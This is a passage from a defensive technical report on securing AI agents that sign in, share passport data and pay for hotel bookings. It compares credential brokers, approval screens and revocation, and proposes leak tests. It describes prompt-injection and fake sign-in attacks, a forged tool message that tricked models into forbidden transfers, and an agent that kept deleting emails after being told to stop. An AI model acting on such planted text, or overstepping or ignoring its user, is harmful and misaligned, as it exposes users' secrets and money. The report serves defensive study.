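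The last row is "refuse" because people often approve unwanted actions when asked. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only 39.6%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

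The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But "ask" postpones a decision without improving it. Booking a room never requires changing the account password, so the broker can block that change without prompting the user.

### How carefully people read prompts

People handled approval prompts poorly before AI agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarize the earlier research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and few understood them. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a browser warning's design strongly affects whether it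 works.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test in which 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

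Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. People who expect malicious requests refuse more of them. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers had only to judge requests, half of which were malicious, and they refused 45% of the malicious ones when shown a conventional prompt. A user who sees one bad request a year probably behaves more like Anthropic's testers.

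Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

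### How many prompts a week

This example assumes that the user's agent carries out eight tasks in a week, which involve 200 searches and page views, 10 sign-ins to saved sites, 20 messages to known contacts, 5 payments to known payees and 5 actions marked "ask" in the table of rules. The time column uses 33.2 seconds per prompt, the median that Hossain and colleagues measured for their most informative screen.

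| Policy | Prompts a week | Time to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 240 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Ask about everything except searches and page views | 40 | 22 minutes |
| Approve a plan for each task, then ask about the 5 risky actions | 13 | 7 minutes |
| Ask only about the 5 risky actions | 5 | 3 minutes |

Nobody will spend over two hours a week on approvals, so under the first policy users would click "Allow" out of habit. The third policy may be worth its eight extra prompts, because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. A plan takes longer to read than a single request, so the seven-minute estimate is probably too low.

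The number of prompts avoided depends on who sets the rules. Over seven days like the one Yan simulated, asking about everything would produce 126 prompts, and following the participants' own rules would still produce 76.

An automated reviewer can further reduce the number of times an agent interrupts the user, by a large margin. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second model approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

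Automatic review hands the decision back to a model. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, far more than the people did. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. Ordinary code should therefore enforce the rules on payees, amounts and passwords, and a model can review the actions that no exact rule covers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide similarly advises developers who see too many routine requests to fix the sandbox's boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

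### What the approval screen must show

An approval request can describe the next step accurately and still hide a leak. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, an approved recipient, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

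The screen therefore has to connect the action to the user's original instruction and to where the data came from. For the hotel, it could show:

| What the user sees | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The original limits | "A hotel in Lisbon, at most €300, free cancellation" | The user's request, word for word |
| The exact payment | €240 to Hotel Example, once | The request that the broker will send |
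| The booking | Lisbon, 12–14 March 2027, free cancellation until 10 March | The hotel's checkout |
| The data that will leave | Name, email address, passport number | The broker's release rules |
| Anything unusual | First payment to this hotel | The broker's own records |

None of this information comes from the agent, because a hijacked agent would write whatever summary the attacker wanted, and an honest one can be wrong about what it did. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Including those messages along with tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorized. A persuasive explanation could mislead a tired person in the same way.

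The agent must not be able to operate or change the approval screen, as with OAuth's consent page, so the broker or the phone's operating system should draw it. The broker must then carry out exactly what the screen showed, and ask again if the hotel, price or terms change. SUDP enforces this with a signature over the operation.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens, each with 20 people. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the screen showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a full log. It was 24.2% with a fourth screen, which had the same facts as the log but summed up the combined effect in one statement, with links to the evidence.

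The first three results support showing more evidence. The added gain from the summary could be due to chance, because its uncertainty range includes zero effect. The fullest screen also took about twice as long as the simplest (33.2 seconds against 16.3), and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The fullest screen is therefore a good choice for five prompts a week, but not for 240.

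### Approval on a second device

When the user is away from the computer, the request can go to a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a standard way to do this, known as CIBA. If the hotel's authorization server supported it, the booking would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the server a request directly, without using a browser. The request identifies the user and the permissions it wants, and can include a short message to display.
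2. The server replies with a request number and an expiry time.
3. The server contacts the user's phone. The user proves their identity there and approves or refuses.
4. The software learns the result in one of three ways: it keeps asking the server (poll), the server tells it that a result is ready (ping), or the server sends the result itself (push).
5. If the user approved, the software receives an access token. Otherwise it receives an error saying that the user refused or that the request expired.

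The password and fingerprint stay between the user and the server. The agent can't press the approval button as long as it has no control over the phone.

CIBA was designed for cases such as a bank teller identifying a customer at a counter. Its binding message is typically a short code, such as "W4SCT", that appears on both devices so the user can check that they belong to the same transaction. When an agent works unattended, nobody is looking at the other device, and a matching code doesn't show the user what is happening there. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the binding message to be a readable statement of purpose. This is better, but the text still comes from the party seeking approval. Ordinary code should write the text, and the amount and dates should be sent as structured data that the server can enforce.

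A hijacked agent could also send repeated approval requests until the user gives in. As an optional defense, CIBA can require the user to supply a secret code before each request, and the software may not store this code. This blocks unwanted prompts, but it also stops the agent from asking for approval while the user is away. Limiting how many requests the server accepts per hour suits agents better.

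Approvals can arrive late too. The sample request in the standard expires after 120 seconds, which is too short if the user is asleep. The software can request a longer expiry time, but by morning the price of the room might have risen from €240 to €310. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has published a draft in which a policy check can return "not yet" with a list of what is missing. Once someone approves, the system checks the policy again before the agent acts, so an old approval for €240 wouldn't allow a €310 booking.

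*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial. If the user refuses a card payment for a booking, the broker should also block other ways of paying for it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### Why revoked access can keep working

Only expiry ends access when nobody notices a problem. To end it sooner, the user or the agent's software asks the authorization server to revoke the token. If the booking interface checks every token with the authorization server, the next request fails. Many interfaces check only the signature and expiry time, which is faster, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A ten-minute token then works for at most ten more minutes, while a 24-hour token could work for most of a day. Revoking the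 refresh token prevents the software from getting new access tokens.

Withdrawing access may not end a browser session. Suppose the agent signs in to a hotel's website with the user's Google account. Google confirms who the user is, and the hotel then creates its own session with its own cookie. If the user later removes the hotel's access in Google's settings, the hotel may never be told, in which case the cookie keeps working. Some sites also leave existing sessions open after a password change, so the user has to look for an option such as "sign out of all devices".

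The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework can close this gap. It lets one provider send others a signed message when, for example, it ends a session or suspects that a password has leaked. If Google sent the hotel such a message, the hotel could end its own session for that user. The framework does not replace signing out, because both companies have to support it and the hotel decides how to respond.

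Ganesan's Agent Authenticator both receives and sends these signals. It destroys the agent's keys when a company's identity provider revokes access, and it sends out a warning if the agent's machine fails a security check. Each signature includes a counter that must go up. If a service receives the same number twice, it revokes the key because someone may have copied it.

### After a suspected leak

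The first steps should stop whatever an attacker can use fastest:

1. **Stop the agent from outside.** Shut down its process and have the broker refuse its requests. A message telling it to stop is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher's agent began deleting emails from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.
2. **Block the money.** Freeze the card, cancel unused payment tokens and mandates, and tell the bank.
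3. **Secure the email account from a clean device.** Whoever controls it can reset most other passwords. Change its password, then sign out every session, because an attacker with the old password could otherwise sign straight back in. Check for new recovery addresses, passkeys and forwarding rules.
4. **Do the same for the other exposed accounts,** starting with any password manager the agent could open.
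5. **Revoke refresh tokens, access tokens and API keys at the services that issued them.**
6. **Save the logs and look for misuse.** Compare the broker's records with each account's history, and cancel any bookings or payments the user didn't want. Restrict access to the logs, since they may contain the leaked secret.
7. **Fix the cause before restarting.** Give the agent new credentials with narrower limits. If it gets the old permissions back and the planted text is still in its notes or inbox, the leak can happen again.

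Someone else can save the logs during the first steps, but nobody should delay freezing a card to do it. A company may have to accept an outage in step 5, because revoking a key immediately also breaks every other program that uses it.

Once the hotel or another site has received a passport number, nobody can take it back. The user can ask the recipient to delete it and ask the passport authority whether to replace the document. A new passport usually has a new number, but the name and date of birth that leaked with the old one stay the same.

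## Comparing four designs on one booking, and testing them

A designer can combine the protections described so far in many ways. Applied to the hotel booking, these four combinations range from the least protected to the most:

| Design | Signing in | Passport number | Paying | When the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds everything | Password in the prompt | In the prompt | The user's real card | Only when making the request |
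| Agent with rules | The same, plus a written rule and a URL checker | The same | The same card, with an instruction to stay under €300 | When the agent decides to ask |
| Broker with standing limits | The broker fills in the password on the saved site | The broker fills it in on the hotel's site | The broker enters a virtual card with a €300 total cap, on saved sites only | In advance, when setting the limits |
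| Broker with one-time approval | The same as with standing limits | The same | The broker sends the hotel a €240 token that works once | On a phone, for this exact booking |

### Five failures in each design

The next table gives the worst outcome of a successful attack, not how often attacks succeed. It assumes that the user has €5,000 of available credit and that the log leaks after the hotel has taken its €240. The malicious software has the user's permissions but not an administrator's, and the broker's store and the approval screen are on other devices.

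| Failure | Design | What leaks | Most the attacker can spend | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-in page | Agent holds everything | Password, then passport number and card if the page asks | €5,000 | Nothing until the bank statement |
| | Agent with rules | The same, if the page fools the model | €5,000 | Perhaps a prompt that names the fake site |
| | Standing limits | Nothing from the broker | €0 | The sign-in fails |
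| | One-time approval | Nothing from the broker | €0 | The sign-in fails |
| Injected instruction on the real site | Agent holds everything | Any secret in the context | €5,000 | Nothing until the bank statement |
| | Agent with rules | The same, if the model obeys | €5,000 | Perhaps an odd prompt |
| | Standing limits | Details on the hotel account's pages | €300, at saved sites | An unwanted booking, afterwards |
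| | One-time approval | Details on the hotel account's pages | €0 without approval | A request to approve the wrong booking |
| Malicious software | Agent holds everything | Every secret | €5,000 | Nothing until the bank statement |
| | Agent with rules | Every secret | €5,000 | Nothing until the bank statement |
| | Standing limits | Session cookie, and whatever the broker types into a page | €300, at any shop | An unknown charge |
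| | One-time approval | Session cookie, and whatever the broker types into a page | €0 without approval | Perhaps an unexpected approval request |
| Leaked log | Agent holds everything | Password, passport number and card | €4,760 | Nothing until the bank statement |
| | Agent with rules | The same | €4,760 | Nothing until the bank statement |
| | Standing limits | Booking details, and any secret a page displayed | €0 | Nothing |
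| | One-time approval | Booking details, and any secret a page displayed | €0 | Nothing |
| Dishonest hotel | Agent holds everything | Passport number and card | €5,000 | A higher charge |
| | Agent with rules | Passport number and card | €5,000 | A higher charge |
| | Standing limits | Passport number and virtual card | €300 | A higher charge |
| | One-time approval | Passport number | €240 | Nothing until a worse room on arrival |

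Written rules, a URL checker and prompts make a loss less likely but don't reduce its size, because the agent still holds every secret. In CredLeakBench, a URL-checking tool reduced leaks and increased completed genuine sign-ins for four of the seven models, but Ahmed and colleagues still measured substantial leakage.

Malicious software can get around part of a broker's protection. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that after a password manager fills in a password, the password stays in the page, where an attacker on the same machine can read it. Password managers also generally don't check whether the form is submitted over a secure connection. A passkey avoids the first problem.

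One-time approval helps most against injected instructions, if the user reads the request. The bank's fraud checks are a weaker backup. In simulations reported in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), a detector caught 99.73% of cases in which an attacker impersonated an agent, but only 72.27% of those in which the attacker had compromised a real one. A compromised agent pays with valid credentials, so the bank has fewer signs of fraud to detect.

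A dishonest hotel is hard to guard against in any design. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated genuine sellers that charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted. Their detectors flagged 3% of these cases, and 4% of cases where the seller delivered a cheaper service at full price. The detectors also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, so they did no better than chance at catching either kind of fraud. The payments were mostly under two cents, and no checkout fixed the price in advance. A hotel checkout does, so a €240 token blocks an overcharge but not a worse room at the agreed price.

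### What the protection costs

The prompt counts below are estimates for one booking, and a European bank may add its own request in any of the designs.

| Design | Prompts | Where it fails to work | New parties to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds everything | 0 | Sites that refuse agents | The company that runs the model, and anyone who can read its logs |
| Agent with rules | About 2 | The same, plus genuine sites that the model refuses | The same, plus the maker of the URL checker |
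| Broker with standing limits | 0 | Sites with no saved address, and unusual forms | The broker and the card issuer |
| Broker with one-time approval | 1 or 2 | The same, plus hotels that don't accept the token, and bookings while the user sleeps | The broker, the token issuer and the maker of the approval device |

Standing limits for the sign-in and one-time approval for the payment make sense when booking a single hotel room. The user answers one prompt, and a hijacked agent can't book the wrong room unnoticed. If the hotel accepts only a typed card number, the broker can wait for the approval and then create a virtual card capped at €240. Standing limits and a low cap would work better for an agent that buys several museum tickets a week, because its user would soon stop reading the prompts.

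### Published tests of the two kinds of design

Three studies from 2026 come close to a direct comparison. The largest, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), describes a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden transfers. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models, with and without a check in ordinary code between the model's request and the transfer.

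When the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let payments through in 25,370 runs. The models requested transfers about equally often with and without the check, so the difference came from the check, not from more careful models.

The most successful trick was a forged message that looked like output from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. Over a full conversation, it worked on seven of the 14 models. It never worked with the check in place, because the check compared the actual recipient with the list and didn't read the conversation.

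Uchibeke's company sells this check. The study included no genuine tasks, so it can't show how often the check would block a payment the user wanted. Five models never paid a forbidden recipient even without the check. The study measured where money went, but not whether a secret leaked.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) tested whether prompts could extract API keys from agents. They succeeded every time in two systems that gave the agent the key, and never with a broker. All the genuine requests succeeded, and the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. The test used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, so the 100% success rate is better evidence of what the design allows than of how often a real model would reveal a key. The test also provides no evidence that the broker prevents misuse, because no unauthorized request succeeded in any of the systems.

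*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests browsing agents on 28 purpose-built, linked websites, with 56 genuine tasks and 56 attacks. The system gives the model variables in place of login details and untrusted text. Ordinary software then asks the user to approve any action that breaks the system's rules on trusted input and on where data may go. The tests let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read the attacker's text, so that the results would reflect these rules rather than the model's caution.

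SPIDES blocked every attack under this assumption, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, the origin-based defense described earlier. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the genuine tasks, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more than an unprotected agent did, partly because safety filters blocked some requests in which the model could see login details.

SPIDES needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SPIDES also got its perfect score under the assumption that the user never approves a harmful request and that the hotel labels the private and user-written parts of its pages.

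No published test appears to run a whole booking through all four designs, or to compare a broker with an agent that has written rules, a URL checker and approval prompts. The table of failures is therefore inferred from how each design works, not measured. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found a similar gap in 39 papers on coding-agent security. None compared a sandbox with an access-control system on a shared benchmark, and designers mostly tested their defenses on attacks they had built themselves.

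### Tests for a finished system

A developer can test the chosen design with invented accounts on copies of the hotel's pages. These criteria suit a brokered design:

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy secrets | Gives each session its own fake password, passport number and card, then runs bookings with hostile reviews | Each value reaches only the field it belongs in |
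| Context, logs and screenshots | Searches all of them for the dummy values | No matches |
| Look-alike origins | Serves the sign-in page with each of CredLeakBench's eight cues, after a redirect, and in a frame from another site | The broker fills in nothing |
| Replay | Resends used approvals and payment tokens, and sends access tokens from a second machine | The broker or service refuses all of them |
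| Over-limit purchases | Tries €301, two bookings of €200, a different payee, and a price change after approval | Nothing beyond the limits goes through |
| Genuine tasks | Runs an honest booking to match each attack | At least 95% finish with no extra prompts |

The 95% figure is a judgment, and the developer should choose it before seeing results. In the replay and over-limit tests, a script rather than the model should send the hostile requests. Otherwise the model might not try to spend €301, and the test wouldn't show whether the broker would have allowed it.

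**Planting dummies.** Security teams have long used fake credentials, called honeytokens, to detect theft. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes an early version by Juels and Rivest, in which decoys in a password database trigger an alarm when a thief tries to use one. The dummies should look real. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) warns that an attacker can recognize dummies made from a template by their prefix, length or checksum. A model might also be less careful with an obviously fake password. Ahmed and colleagues gave their dummies an explicit prefix, which makes them easy to find in a log but risks revealing that they are fake.

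Dummies can stay in place after launch, like Hartman's decoy keys. If a thief finds m real secrets and k dummies and tries one at random, the chance of an alarm is:

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the alarm fails. With one real key and nine dummies, P is at most 90%. In a brokered design, the agent's environment should contain no real keys, so m is zero and any key a thief finds there and tries will be a dummy.

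The search for leaked secrets should cover everything sent to the model, captured network traffic, tool-call logs, error reports, the agent's notes and the text in screenshots. It should also look for encoded and split versions of each value. One action can leak a secret in two places. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 22 tasks in which credentials reach a Google service inside an ordinary email or upload and also remain in the local log.

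Planting several dummy secrets lets testers count how many leak. *ClawSafety* (2026) planted five per case, and in one case a Claude Sonnet agent copied all five into an email draft. But a text search won't find a fact that the agent reveals by the option it chooses. To detect such leaks, Shahriar and colleagues ran the same task with different private facts, and with none, and compared the agent's choices.

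A broker that does nothing would pass every leak test, so the tester also needs to check that the broker can sign in. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, ran 16 checks on their own company's broker. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program that made it never had the key. The key did not appear in the program's environment variables or in 12 common file locations, and three sites that echo back whatever they receive returned no key.

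In the same study, a connection to another service leaked nothing, but it didn't work because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. The researchers did not test redirects or browser tools, both of which matter for a hotel's sign-in page. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which browser autofill released personal data into hidden fields, so the tester should add hidden fields to the genuine page.

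*APEX* (2026) reports that single-use payment tokens blocked every replay attack in its tests, though the whole payment step raised the response time from 8.0 to 86.9 milliseconds. Testers should vary each attack. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands, in which 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

### What a clean result proves

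If the system leaks with probability p in each run, the chance of no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent runs with no leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 300 clean runs, a true leak rate above about 1% is therefore unlikely, but a system that leaks once in 200 runs on average would still pass a 300-run test about 22% of the time. If one of the 300 runs leaks, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

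Repeating the same attack adds little evidence. Uchibeke's 69,297 clean runs would give a bound of 0.0043% if each counted separately, but the attacks came from only 790 contest sessions, so Uchibeke reports 3/790, or 0.38%. Likewise, 300 runs that try ten fake pages 30 times each may be worth little more than ten runs, for which the bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a new method may succeed every time.

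In a design that relies on the model's judgment, this bound is the main evidence of safety, and it no longer applies once the developer changes the model. A broker's address check should give the same answer every time, so the developer tests it to find mistakes in the code and settings. Even one leak from a broker is a fault that the developer should fix before starting the 300 runs again. The developer should also repeat the tests after any change to the broker, the browser or the payment provider.
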